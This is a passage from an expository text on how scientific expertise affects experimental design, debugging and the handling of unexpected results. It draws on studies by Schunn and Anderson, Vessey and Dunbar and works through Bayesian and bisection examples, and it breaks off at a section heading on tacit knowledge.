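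Schunn and Anderson also wrote a program that designed experiments in the same laboratory. It normally varied only what it needed to test a theory, but it added another variable if it had stored knowledge that this variable interacted with one it was already varying. Without that knowledge, it designed simpler experiments, as the task experts did. Its experiments were simpler than people's overall, but the differences between its versions were about as large as those between the groups of people. Knowledge of interactions could therefore explain why the domain experts designed larger experiments, though other explanations remain possible.

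### What the professors had in common

Schunn and Anderson assessed particular skills using recordings of participants thinking aloud, their designs and their final conclusions. The table gives some of the results.

| | Domain experts | Task experts | Students, higher maths | Students, lower maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
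| Broke simple rules for choosing values (average rate) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment where every score was above 90% or every score below 10% | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Saw that spacing affects forgetting, if their experiments could show it | 100% | 75% | 44% | 11% |
| Reported an interaction that wasn't there | 0% | 17% | 43% | 31% |
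| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |

The most basic difference, shown in the first row, is that many students never mentioned the theories they were supposed to be testing. In their first experiments, these students mostly varied the number of study sessions, which was the first item on the screen but had little to do with either theory. A student who works through a menu in order may need many experiments to reach the informative ones.

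Both groups of professors always followed the simple rules for choosing values, such as not comparing two study sessions with three when the program allows two with five.

Other skills depended on knowing about memory. If every group remembers over 90% of the words, there's hardly any room for spacing to make a difference, so the experiment reveals little. None of the domain experts ran such an experiment, but one task expert and six students did. Five of these seven people then corrected the problem by changing the delay before the test, and another did so by changing the spacing. They seem to have understood what was wrong but not known in advance which delays would cause it. (The differences between groups on this measure could be due to chance.)

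Domain experts were also more likely to vary the kind of test, because they knew that many memory effects appear only on some tests. They always chose delays in the same range as the time between sessions, which a proper test of frequency regularity requires, while the task experts and students often didn't.

Schunn and Anderson classed three skills as specific to memory research and ten as general, then averaged performance within each set. On the specific skills, the domain experts did much better than everyone else, and the task experts did no better than the students. On the general skills, both groups of professors did about equally well and far better than the students. Schunn and Anderson conclude that scientific expertise includes both kinds of skill.

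The number of experiments doesn't follow this pattern neatly. The task experts had the general skills but ran nearly as many experiments as the students. Their skills probably made each experiment more useful and their conclusions more accurate, but the number of experiments doesn't measure either.

### Intelligence or training

Professors may also be more intelligent than the average undergraduate. To check whether this explained the results, Schunn and Anderson split the students by their scores on the maths part of the SAT, a US college entrance test. The halves averaged 728 and 586, but the higher-scoring half did only slightly better on the general skills overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schunn and Anderson therefore attribute the professors' advantage to research experience.

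The higher-scoring students differed greatly from the others on one skill, using experiments to test theories. Nine of the 14 higher-scoring students mentioned a theory while designing their experiments, compared with one of the 16 others. This is arguably the most important skill on the list, so general ability may matter more than the overall average suggests. The students' subjects may also have contributed to the difference, since six of the higher-scoring group were studying computer science, engineering or mathematics, compared with one of the others.

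*Acquiring Expertise in Science* adds 63 psychology students, 22 who had not yet taken a research methods course and 41 who had just finished one. Students with higher and lower SAT scores did not differ in the skills, which strengthens the case that the skills come from training.

Students who had taken the course were more likely to mention the theories when designing experiments and interpreting results. They were no better at spotting interactions, even though their instructors rated this as the skill they covered most. Having a better idea of what experiments are for also didn't lead them to run fewer. They ran about the same number as students who hadn't taken the course (5.8 and 5.5).

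Unlike the first group, students in this sample who had not taken the course rarely reported interactions that weren't there, so the first group's trouble with random error may not be typical of undergraduates.

### Designs on paper

In two earlier studies, participants proposed plans but never saw any results. In 1983 Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and say how they would raise poor crop yields. According to Schunn and Anderson, the participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who didn't, chemists, and students taking a course on Soviet policy.

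Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists did no better than the students and, like them, quickly offered many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument.

The chemists' results suggest that scientific training doesn't help with every kind of problem. But raising Soviet crop yields was a policy question, with no experiment to design. The chemists may also have had useful skills but known too little about the subject to apply them.

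The cola study, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993), was closer to laboratory science. It found that psychologists who didn't study taste still divided the problem into parts and solved them in a sensible order. Like the taste researchers, they imagined how their study would run and filled in the details step by step. Graduate students and undergraduates were less systematic.

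But the taste researchers' designs were much better, according to other taste researchers. The other psychologists' designs were logical, but practical problems often made them unlikely to work. The judges may have favoured the methods of their own field, though they were also the most likely to know what would work.

Schunn and Anderson suggest that these psychologists might have improved their designs if they had seen some results. That is plausible, but in a real laboratory they would have used up an experiment on each design that failed. Every experiment in the simulated memory laboratory ran without problems, so the simulation may underestimate how many experiments researchers can avoid by knowing their field.

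### Graduate students working in and out of their own field

The professors in the memory study were all psychologists, so the task experts may have recognised a familiar kind of problem. Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, tested graduate students from two fields that are further apart, 11 in biology and 17 in industrial and organisational psychology (the study of people at work). They also tested 33 undergraduates.

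Everyone worked on two problems with the same underlying structure. One was to find out how six properties of water, such as temperature and acidity, affect bacteria that cause sores on fish. The other was to find out how managers' characteristics affect the objectivity of their staff appraisals. Each graduate student therefore worked once as a domain expert and once as a task expert. Comparing the same student in both roles is fairer than comparing different people.

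| Average per problem | Graduate students | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 47 | 37 |
| Minutes | 47 | 39 |
| Variables changed from one experiment to the next | 1.23 | 1.42 |

The graduate students ran more experiments than the undergraduates, although this difference could be due to chance. They also tried a wider range of values, changed fewer things at a time and drew more accurate conclusions. They wrote longer notes and recorded hypotheses in them more often, while the undergraduates took very few notes. Test scores didn't predict performance on any of the main measures.

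Knowing the field made no detectable difference for the graduate students, who ran 48 experiments in their own field and 45 in the other and did about equally well in both. This agrees with the memory study's finding that general skills carry over to another field, but not with its finding that domain experts need fewer experiments.

The two studies differed in what they counted as an experiment. In the memory study, one experiment could have a dozen conditions or more. In Harrison and Schunn's laboratory, each experiment had a single combination of settings, and people had to compare it with earlier ones, so a count of 47 experiments is a count of 47 conditions. When experts couldn't put many conditions into one experiment, they no longer appeared to run fewer experiments.

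There are other possible reasons. Some of the graduate students had completed only two years of study, so they knew less about their fields than professors do. Participants also had to report the size of each effect and any critical values, which general knowledge of the field rarely provides. Harrison and Schunn had also altered two of the six variables in each problem. One worked in the opposite direction from what theory predicts, and the other gave extreme results over a fifth of its range. Participants who knew the textbook answer therefore still had reason to run the experiment.

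*Comparing novice and expert inquiry*, a research brief, describes another study in which students who knew little about the subject experimented in much the same way as more expert groups, but had more trouble developing and testing models of what they were studying. This fits the view that knowledge helps people interpret experiments, and suggests that trained groups don't always experiment better.

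### How far the memory study can be trusted

With four domain experts and six task experts, a statistical test would reliably detect only a difference of at least about two standard deviations, so the groups could differ substantially in general skills without the study showing it. Schunn and Anderson reply that the task experts did nearly as well as possible on these skills, leaving the domain experts little room to do better. This is convincing for a skill like using the theories, where all ten professors succeeded, but less so for noticing that spacing affects forgetting, because only two domain experts and four task experts had run experiments that could show the effect.

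The simulation may also have made the domain experts' knowledge unusually reliable. Its formula followed published findings, and the theory it mostly favoured was similar to one that Anderson had helped develop. Memory researchers who knew this literature could expect many of the results. Their knowledge would help less on a problem whose answer no one expected.

However, the laboratory may have hidden some of the advantages of expertise, because it supplied the theories, the variables and the kind of experiment that participants would otherwise have had to think of themselves. In the Battleship study, most people could recognise a good question but few could invent one, so choosing from a menu may have helped the students more than it helped the professors.

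Finally, a larger design required nothing more of participants than extra predictions, which they could skip. Large designs suit memory research because each trial takes little time, and the domain experts may have been used to running them. A biologist who needs a week of work for each added condition has good reason to run smaller experiments, however much she knows.

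## How skilled and novice programmers find bugs

A programmer looking for a bug, a fault that makes a program work incorrectly, is doing a small piece of research. She thinks of possible causes, changes something or looks inside the program, and runs it again. Each run is an experiment that usually takes almost no time or effort, and another run shows whether a repair has worked.

### One faulty change among 1,024

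Suppose a program worked last month, programmers have made 1,024 changes to it since, and one of those changes now makes it crash. A newcomer can find the faulty change without understanding the program at all, using a method programmers call bisection. She rebuilds the program as it stood after the first 512 changes and runs it. If it crashes, the faulty change is among the first 512; otherwise it is among the last 512. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so she always finds the faulty one in 10 tests.

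A colleague who knows the program well gives one particular change a probability of one half. He undoes that change alone and runs the program. Half the time the crash is gone and he has finished. Otherwise he bisects the other 1,023 changes, which takes 10 more tests, so his average is:

(½ × 1) + (½ × 11) = 6 tests

He started with 6 bits of uncertainty and she started with 10, so neither could do better in terms of expected information gain with two-outcome tests.

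If the change he suspects is no more likely than any other to have caused the bug, he will almost always need 11 tests, one more than the newcomer. Because a wrong hunch adds only one test and a right one saves nine, checking the suspect first takes fewer tests on average than plain bisection whenever the hunch is right more than one time in ten.

Hunches waste time when a programmer won't give them up. If the colleague tests another 20 changes he suspects, one by one, and none of them caused the bug, he will need 31 tests in total. He might also decide that he undid the first change incorrectly, and spend the afternoon on it.

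### Experienced programmers and students

In a 1975 study, John Gould gave professional programmers printed programs, each with one bug, and timed how long they took to find it. They were faster with programs they had worked on before. Knowing a program may have left them with fewer possible causes to consider, or they may just have had less to read. Gould didn't compare the programmers with novices, and most of the programmers worked from the printouts although they could have used a computer. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many tests experts need.

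Jeffries (1982), Gugerty and Olson (1986), and Nanja and Cook (1987) compared how graduate students, as experts, and undergraduates, as novices, find bugs.

| | Jeffries | Gugerty and Olson | Nanja and Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Several in each program | One in each program | Several |
| Running the program | Nobody could; they had printed copies | Experts made the program print intermediate values 50% of the time, novices 30% | Experts fixed several bugs before running it again; novices ran it after each fix |
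| Hypotheses | Experts' were more often correct | Experts' were better | Not compared |
| Reading | Experts read the code in the order the computer executes it; novices read from top to bottom | Experts understood the program better | Experts worked to understand the program first; novices used trial and error |
| New bugs | Experts rarely added any; novices did | Experts added few or none | Experts added none; novices added many |

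The experts did better than the novices in all three studies. In Jeffries's study, for example, the experts missed 8% of the bugs and the novices missed 21%. But Jeffries studied only six experts and four novices, and Nanja and Cook studied only 18 people in three groups.

Only Nanja and Cook's study bears directly on whether experts run fewer tests. Their experts seem to have saved runs by checking several repairs at once, which works well for people whose repairs are usually right. If each of three repairs has a 95% chance of being right, there is an 86% chance that all three are right and a single run will confirm them. If each has a 60% chance, that falls to 22%, and when the run fails the programmer has to work out which repair was wrong. The novices may therefore have been sensible to check each repair separately.

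Printing intermediate values also gets more information out of each run, so the experts in these two studies resemble the memory researchers, who ran fewer but larger experiments.

Programmers who avoid introducing new bugs also need fewer runs, even if they are no better at choosing tests. A novice who breaks something while trying to fix a bug has two faults to find, and the second can hide the first.

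The source of the experts' advantage is less clear. Wescourt and Hemphill (1978), in *Representing and Teaching Knowledge for Troubleshooting/Debugging*, examined a lot of data from programming students and a little from experienced programmers. They suggested that experts may not have better general strategies, and may instead rely on specific, sometimes idiosyncratic knowledge from past bugs. Some novices lacked this knowledge and also had poor strategies. They tested too little to notice bugs, ignored clues in a bug's effects, made small and sometimes irrational repairs too readily, and were bad at undoing repairs that hadn't worked.

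Wescourt and Hemphill then gave some novices a text explaining better strategies. They seemed to use some of the strategies slightly more, but, like the students who were told to look for refutations, they solved no more problems than the others. The study was small and had other problems, so it can't rule out a benefit. In the 1980s, David Klahr and Sharon Carver had more success teaching children a step-by-step debugging procedure, which improved their programming.

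Practice alone may not correct poor strategies. Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues point out in *Debugging* that students usually debug outside class and often alone, so teachers rarely watch them do it. A student who eventually fixes a bug by trial and error may never learn that there was a quicker way.

### Giving up a wrong idea

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, recorded 16 professional programmers in Brisbane thinking aloud as they looked for the one instruction missing from a printed program. The program produced a sales report that should have shown each customer's number once, on the row for that customer's first purchase. In one version, the error made the program repeat the number on every row, starting with the second customer.

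The programmers stated 19 hypotheses in all. Nine were that the program did not clear each row after printing it, but that error would also have spoiled the first customer's rows, which were correct. Five were that the program did not update its record of the previous number, but that would have produced a subtotal after every row. The programmers could have ruled out both ideas from the report alone. Vessey notes that they tended to search for the instruction they thought was missing without working out what the report would look like without it.

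Vessey classed eight of the programmers as experts because they worked smoothly, rarely switching activities, rechecking the problem or jumping to another part of the program. The experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average, and the eight novices took 28 minutes 3 seconds. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices', but the experts were less committed to them and kept reading, while four novices held on to an early idea. Novices made all eight wrong repairs, and two novices kept proposing changes in the hope that one would be right.

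However, Vessey's way of sorting programmers probably exaggerates the gap. A programmer who is stuck for half an hour has more time to jump around, and one who proposes a wrong repair has to go back to the problem, so slow or mistaken programmers would tend to end up in the novice group. The programmers' managers had also rated them beforehand, mainly by years of experience. By those ratings, the experts averaged 20 minutes 24 seconds and the novices 23 minutes 19 seconds, and the fastest programmer had been in the job for two weeks.

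The study also casts doubt on the idea that experts read code in a special order. Five of Vessey's experts read the program from top to bottom, as Jeffries's novices had, while four of Vessey's novices followed the order of execution. Three experts but no novices read part of the program before looking at what was wrong with the report. Overall, though, the novices looked at more sections of the program.

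### Knowing where and knowing why

In four experiments published in 1987, Katz and Anderson studied students debugging Lisp programs. The students could usually fix a bug once they had found it. Their search strategy affected which lines they looked at but made little difference to how well they judged those lines. Choosing where to look and interpreting what is there therefore seem to be separate skills, at least in students. The experiments included no experts, so they can't show which skill improves more with experience.

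Finding the right line isn't always enough to fix a bug. Alaboudi and LaToza's *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* describes a professional developer who got an error message while building a face-detection program in front of an online audience. He spent about 20 minutes trying suggestions from the internet, such as changing compilers. Then two viewers suggested that he hadn't properly connected the program to a library, a collection of ready-made code. He searched for three words on that subject and fixed the problem.

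Alaboudi and LaToza then ran an experiment with 20 people on a graduate software engineering course, many of whom also worked as developers. Each debugged three web programs of about 40 lines. They watched each program fail, then read its code, and only then could change and run it. Without help, they wrote down 27 hypotheses before seeing the code, and three were correct. By the end they had written 38, of which 15 were correct.

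For one program, each participant received two possible locations for the bug, one of them correct. For another, they received two possible causes, one of them correct, and instructions for testing each.

| Help | Attempts that fixed the bug |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two suspect places | 13 of 20 |
| Two possible causes | 16 of 20 |

After adjusting for experience and for differences between the programs, Alaboudi and LaToza estimated that suggesting causes multiplied the odds of success by 6.2. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that people succeeded six times as often.) Suggesting places multiplied the odds by 1.4, an effect that could easily be due to chance. In the same analysis, each year of industry experience multiplied the odds by 1.14, so suggesting causes raised the odds about as much as 14 years of experience.

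That comparison is very rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of suggesting causes runs from just over 1 to about 35. The suggestions also revealed much of the fix. One explained that a command returns a collection of items that the programmer has to go through one at a time, which is most of the repair. And people may not need much help finding where the bug is in a 40-line program.

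Still, the result points to a limit of bisection, which identifies the faulty change but doesn't explain it. The programmer may see the cause at once if the change is five lines long. But if it is 500 lines long, or uses a command she has misunderstood, she still needs a good hypothesis, which an experienced programmer is more likely to have.

### Slow, costly and unreliable runs

The colleague who suspected one change saved four tests on average. An hour spent reading the program to form that suspicion is worthwhile if each test takes a day, but not if each takes a second. Someone who debugs by trial and error may be lazy, or may have noticed that the tests run quickly.

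When tests are slow, it can also help to run several at once, as the researcher with two batches of three experiments did. Bisection would take ten days at one test a day. With three computers, the newcomer could test the program after 256, 512 and 768 changes on the same day, which narrows the search to a quarter of the changes. She would finish in five days, but she would run 15 tests instead of 10.

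Unreliable results are a bigger problem. Suppose the faulty change makes the program crash in only half of its runs. If the newcomer still runs each version only once as she bisects, she will sometimes mistake a faulty version for a sound one and discard the half that contains the faulty change. Her chance of getting through all ten steps without making this mistake is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. She could raise it to 96% by accepting a version as sound only after seven runs without a crash, but she would then need about 45 runs, which would take most of a year in a laboratory where each run takes a week.

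Bisection also depends on conditions that research often doesn't meet. It needs a version that worked, and a new laboratory method may never have worked. It can mislead when two changes cause a crash only in combination. The newcomer would blame the later change, and undoing it would stop the crash, so she might never learn that the earlier one contributed.

Finally, Gould's programmers knew that each program contained exactly one bug. A medical researcher looking for the cause of a disease doesn't know whether there is one cause or several, and may not be able to remove a suspected cause to see whether the disease goes away.

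## What observers recorded in working laboratories, and how unexpected results are handled

A biologist whose sample gives no signal can't be sure the result is real, because the cells may have died or a chemical may have gone bad. Most of the laboratory tasks described so far leave this problem out. To see how scientists deal with it, Kevin Dunbar, who had built the simulated genetics laboratory, spent a year in real laboratories.

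Dunbar reports in *How scientists think* (1997) that he identified six world-renowned scientists at a major US university, all of whom agreed to take part, and picked four of their laboratories. He spent the first four months getting to know the people and their work. He also read grant proposals and drafts of papers, but his main source was the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents new results and the others question them. He recorded the meetings and interviewed the presenter before and after each one. Transcribers trained in molecular biology typed up the recordings, and coders classified each statement, for example by the kind of reasoning it contained.

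In most studies of problem solving, psychologists have to ask people to think aloud. Scientists at a meeting do so without being asked, because they have to persuade each other.

### Borrowing from earlier experiments

In 16 of these meetings, four from each laboratory, the scientists made 99 analogies. Forty were within the same organism, 57 compared the organism under study with a different one, and only two came from outside biology. The scientists used both of those to explain a point to colleagues. Popular accounts of discovery, by contrast, favour distant comparisons, such as Ernest Rutherford likening the atom to the solar system.

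Thirty-one of the analogies helped someone design an experiment or repair one that had failed. A scientist whose procedure wasn't working might remember a similar procedure and borrow a step from it. When scientists drew an analogy within the same organism, they usually recalled a specific case, and most of those cases were earlier experiments in their own laboratory.

A scientist who remembers many experiments has less to invent, and inventing was the hard part in the Battleship study. But scientists found more than half of their comparisons with other organisms by searching a computer database for genes with a similar sequence, rather than by remembering them. A newcomer can do the same search, although she may not know how to interpret the match.

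Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, add that scientists often based their analogies on how things work, while participants in many psychology experiments rely on superficial similarities. The scientists were also discussing topics they knew well, which participants in such experiments seldom do.

### Building checks into an experiment

Baker and Dunbar (1996), in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*, followed the planning of one experiment at a meeting of a Canadian immunology laboratory. A graduate student they call Ellen wanted to know which cells in a tissue contained a certain enzyme. She applied a DNA probe to see where it stuck, but she had never got this method to work, and each attempt took five or six weeks.

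Ellen planned to try a different way of preserving the tissue. Her supervisor insisted that she also include a positive control, cells in which the probe was already known to give a signal. Without it, a blank result could mean either that the enzyme was absent or that the method had failed again.

The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose Ellen thinks there is an even chance that the enzyme is present and, separately, an even chance that the method works. Without the control, she sees a signal only if both are true, which happens one time in four. The other three times she is left with a one-in-three chance that the enzyme is there, or 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Her expected information gain is:

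1 − (3/4 × 0.92) = 0.31 bits

With the control, she learns the answer for certain whenever the method works, which is half the time, so she gains 0.5 bits. She also learns whether the method works, which she needs to know before planning the next attempt.

She planned to fit the variations into two experiments, not the ten her supervisor feared, because testing them one at a time and waiting weeks for each result would have taken most of a year. Like the memory researchers, she put more conditions into fewer rounds. This seems to be normal in such laboratories. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, counted 70 conditions in 16 experiments at one of the laboratories Dunbar observed.

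Ellen's hypothesis hardly came up at the meeting. Her colleagues wanted to know whether the results would be interpretable, whether the method was likely to work, how much effort it would take, and whether other scientists would accept the outcome. One meeting can't show how common this is, but it suggests that much of the skill of designing experiments goes into getting a clear answer to a question somebody has already chosen.

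### How often results surprised the scientists

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings from three of the molecular biology laboratories. The scientists reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 (53%) conflicted with their predictions. Dunbar's slides for a Gender Summit talk give a range of 30% to 70% of the findings at a meeting.

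When a result matched the prediction, the scientists usually moved on to the next planned step. When it didn't, they mostly blamed the method, suspecting for instance that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They followed up 154 of the 223 unexpected results, by repeating the experiment, changing the method or running similar controls. The surprise came back 84 times, and by then their explanations had changed:

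| | Unexpected results | Blamed on the method | Explained by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After it recurred | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

These scientists were experts in their fields working on their own problems, and they still predicted fewer than half of their results correctly. Knowing a field evidently doesn't let people predict much about its open questions. An even split between expected and surprising results may be a good sign, because experiments are most informative when their outcomes are that uncertain, but only if the surprises reflect the phenomenon being studied rather than an error such as a contaminated sample.

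Classifying a result as unexpected is also partly a matter of judgement. Baker found 27 unexpected results among the 70 conditions she studied. Dunbar's chapter, which apparently describes the same four meetings, reports 18 and classes more of the results as exploratory, meaning that the scientist had made no prediction.

### Whether blaming the method is a bias

Explaining away nine surprises in ten looks like confirmation bias. Whether it is depends on how often experiments go wrong.

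The follow-ups give a rough estimate of the error rate. In 70 of the 154 cases the surprise did not return, which suggests that at least 45% of these surprises were errors. If the scientists were also right to keep blaming the method in 33 of the cases where it did return, the figure rises to 67%. If the same rates held for all 223 surprises, between 24% and 36% of all 417 results would be wrong. This range is approximate because some follow-ups used a different method. Baker and Dunbar report that biologists commonly say at least half of experiments fail to work. An error rate of 40% lies between these two estimates.

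Suppose a biologist is 80% sure of her theory. To keep the sum simple, assume that she gets an unexpected result whenever the theory is wrong or the experiment fails. If p is her prior for the theory and e is the error rate, Bayes' rule gives:

p(theory right | surprise) = (p × e) / (p × e + 1 − p)

With p at 0.8 and e at 0.4, this is 0.32 / 0.52, or 62%. After one surprise, she should still think the theory is probably right and the experiment probably failed. If she repeats the experiment and gets the same result, the probability falls to 39%, and she should doubt the theory. The table shows how much these results depend on the error rate.

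| Error rate | Theory right after one surprise | After two | After three | Expected information gain of the first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | 0.64 bits |
| 10% | 29% | 4% | under 1% | 0.48 bits |
| 40% | 62% | 39% | 20% | 0.22 bits |

At a 40% error rate, the scientists were sensible to blame the method first, check, and turn to theory when the surprise came back. With equipment that fails one time in 50, the same reaction to a first surprise would be a serious mistake. People may look stubborn in psychology experiments partly because they have learned from long experience that results can be wrong.

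The last column is relevant to how many experiments a person needs. A biologist whose experiments fail one time in ten learns more than twice as much from each one as a colleague whose experiments fail four times in ten, even if both have the same theory and choose the same tests. Some experts may therefore need fewer experiments because fewer of theirs fail.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and often they aren't. If a chemical is contaminated, using it again will probably produce the same false result. Suppose an experiment that failed once has an 80% chance of failing in the same way when repeated. Then the theory still has a 56% chance of being right after two surprises, and the biologist would learn more from changing the method than from repeating it.

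The first of two better grounds for suspecting bias is that the scientists didn't check the results they liked. Not checking does little harm if failed experiments rarely give the predicted result. Even if one failure in ten gave it, the biologist's theory would be wrong less than 2% of the time when her prediction came true. Not checking is more dangerous with methods that can produce a false success. A scientist warned about this in one of the two distant analogies, comparing the polymerase chain reaction, which makes huge numbers of copies of a piece of DNA, to a monkey at a typewriter that eventually types Shakespeare.

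The other reason is that the scientists did not follow up 69 unexpected results. If those were like the ones they did pursue, between 23 and 38 of them were real. The scientists may have known which ones to drop, but nobody checked whether they did.

### Other ways of responding to contrary data

Psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer used psychological studies and the history of science to list responses to data that contradict a theory. Baker gives the seven responses in the 1993 version. Suppose a gardener believes that a fertiliser makes tomatoes grow faster, but the plants she fed have grown more slowly than the rest.

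| Response | What the gardener does |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Carries on feeding the plants and never mentions it |
| Reject the data | Decides that someone swapped the labels |
| Exclude the data | Decides that her theory was never about this variety |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Expects to find an explanation some day |
| Reinterpret the data | Decides that the fed plants are growing roots first |
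| Change the theory slightly | Decides that the fertiliser works only in full sun |
| Change the theory | Decides that the fertiliser doesn't help |

In 1998 Chinn and Brewer tested the list on 168 undergraduates and added an eighth response, being unsure whether the data were valid. Most of the biologists' first reactions were rejection or this kind of doubt. The list records only what a person thinks at one moment, so it does not distinguish a gardener who blames the labels and then replants with new ones from one who blames the labels and forgets about it.

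Baker's immunologists seem to have behaved quite differently from the scientists in the other three laboratories. Of the 179 blocks of reasoning that either explained away an unexpected result or built theory from it, only 18 tried to explain it away. For expected results, it was 9 of 42. The immunologists may have been more open to surprises, but Baker's measure was also different, because she counted blocks of reasoning rather than results. Blaming the incubator takes one sentence, while a new theory can take half an hour, so a laboratory could blame the method for most of its surprises and still spend most of the meeting on theory. Baker notes that a few unexpected results took up much of the discussion.

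Dunbar found that scientists' response to a surprise also depended on the stage of the project. They ignored a surprise if it came early and contradicted only a working assumption about how to get the experiment going. They paid attention if it came late or contradicted a central belief of the field. He points out that students in psychology experiments are always at an early stage and have no central beliefs at stake, which is the one situation where scientists also ignore surprises.

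### Students and experts facing a surprise

Fugelsang and colleagues looked for the same caution in 32 students, who judged whether a red pill made people happy. In one version, the pill acted on a brain chemical linked to mood. In another, it stopped a bacterium from reproducing, which gave no reason to expect an effect on mood. The students then saw outcomes for 40 imaginary patients, ten at a time, which showed either a strong or a weak link between the pill and happiness.

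On a five-point scale, a strong link raised the students' ratings by 2.0 points more than a weak one when the pill's effect was plausible, but by only 1.3 points when it wasn't. This difference was clear after 10, 20 and 30 patients but no longer statistically significant after 40. So the students, like the biologists, were slow to believe an implausible result but accepted it as evidence accumulated. However, the students couldn't blame the method or choose the next experiment, so the study can't show whether scientists handle surprises better.

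Knowing that errors are possible can also make people less efficient. In a 1986 experiment by Michael Gorman, which Baker describes, people tried to discover a rule after being warned that some of the answers might be wrong. None were, but people told to try to disprove their ideas succeeded less often after the warning, partly because they used some of their tests to double-check. Gorman later concluded that the possibility of error protects a favourite hypothesis from contrary evidence. Dunbar and Klahr (2012) report in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning* that other researchers have not confirmed this.

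Researchers have rarely watched experts puzzle over an anomaly in their own subject. In 2000 Eugenio Alberdi, Derek Sleeman and Meg Korpi asked five professional botanists to work out what defined a category of plants from examples that did and didn't belong to it. The defining feature was unusual, so some examples were puzzling, and the botanists drew on their knowledge of plants to make sense of them. The study included no novices, so it is hard to tell how much that knowledge helped.

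Susan Trickett, Gregory Trafton and Christian Schunn studied novices as well as experts in research published in 2009. They found that physicists tended to deal with an anomaly by mental simulation, imagining how a process would unfold if a certain explanation were true. Expert meteorologists more often mentally altered a weather image, while novice meteorologists compared one image with another. Mental simulation can rule out an explanation without running an experiment, but it is only as reliable as the person's knowledge of the process.

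Scientists also build simulations outside their heads. Nancy Nersessian, who discusses her methods in *Why/How to Study Scientific Thinking*, observed bioengineering laboratories over several years. In one, researchers grew living neurons in a dish and tried to train the network they formed. Bursts of activity kept spreading across the dish, and the researchers treated them as noise to suppress. One of them then built a computer model of the dish that revealed patterns in the bursts. The group began using the bursts as a signal. They could inspect and rerun the model in ways they could not with the living cells.

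### What a group can add

The most striking moment in Dunbar's recordings also began with an unexpected result. A postdoc (a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate) was studying two diseases in which immune cells attack the body, one in the heart and one in the joints. He expected each kind of cell to go only to the organ it attacked, but he found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the two kinds had in common that could let them into both organs. The postdoc recalled a colleague's experiment, others took up the idea, and the group realised that getting into an organ and starting the disease there, which they had treated as one mechanism, had to be two.

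They reached this idea by reasoning further about a result they already had, without running another experiment. Several people supplied parts of the argument, and the discussion led to experiments to test the idea.

In a talk at another laboratory, a postdoc drew 11 conclusions about how HIV works, and colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Dunbar doesn't report how many of the corrections were right. In that laboratory, about 30% of inferences combined premises from more than one person. *Distributed Reasoning*, an analysis of this kind of shared thinking, found that it concentrated on future research, where it could save experiments.

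The postdoc who had studied the two diseases soon forgot how the discovery happened. Dunbar asked him about it a week later, and again after one, three and nine months. He never mentioned the analogies made at the meeting or the reasoning others had contributed.

His forgetting is a reason to be cautious about interviews with scientists. In 2021 Argenta Price and colleagues published a study of 52 successful scientists and engineers, who described how they had solved an important problem in their work. Their accounts involved the same 29 kinds of decision across all the fields, but the experts relied heavily on models specific to their own field to predict what would happen and make these decisions. This fits the mix of general and specific skills in the memory study. But people can describe only the decisions they remember making, and the researchers interviewed no novices.

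### Why some laboratories made more progress

The four laboratories in Dunbar's study had very different years:

| Laboratory | What happened to the projects he followed | Analogies in four meetings |
|---|---|---|
| A (immunology) | Two discoveries, one failure, one with little progress | 25 |
| B (bacterial genes) | One led to two papers but missed its goal; one made minimal progress | 30 |
| C (parasites) | All four led to significant breakthroughs | 31 |
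| D (HIV) | A new model of part of how the virus works | 13 |

Dunbar attributes laboratories' success to taking risks, paying attention to surprises and bringing together people with different backgrounds. *How real science labs work* (2014), a blog post about his 1995 paper on the same research, repeats his advice to mix safe and risky projects and to give people overlapping projects so that they have reason to talk.

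This is sensible advice, but four laboratories are too few to test it. The number of analogies doesn't explain the results, since Laboratory B made almost as many as Laboratory C and more than twice as many as Laboratory D. The kinds of analogy may have mattered more. Laboratory B may also have had a harder problem or worse luck. All four were leading laboratories, so there was no ordinary one for comparison. Someone would have to give several laboratories the same problem to find out whether a better laboratory needs fewer experiments.

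Dunbar has described two laboratories that happened to have the same problem, in which proteins stuck to a filter and ruined the measurements. One consisted of specialists in the bacterium *E. coli*, who spent several weeks testing one fix after another until one worked. The other had biochemists, geneticists, molecular biologists and medical students. None of them was an expert on proteins, but they discussed the problem at a meeting and soon had a solution.

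The specialists knew more about their organism than anyone else but still needed many more tests than the second laboratory, apparently because their knowledge had little to do with sticky proteins. This is only one case, and the second laboratory may just have hit on the right idea early. But it illustrates that even an expert's problems often fall outside their domain, and that a colleague may have the knowledge needed to solve them.

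## Skills that are not written down, and how scientists know an experiment worked

Some of what scientists know takes longer to pass on than a fact about proteins, because nobody can put it fully into words. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, called this tacit knowledge in the 1950s. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most riders can't explain how they stay upright, and a beginner who memorised the physics would still fall off.

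### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

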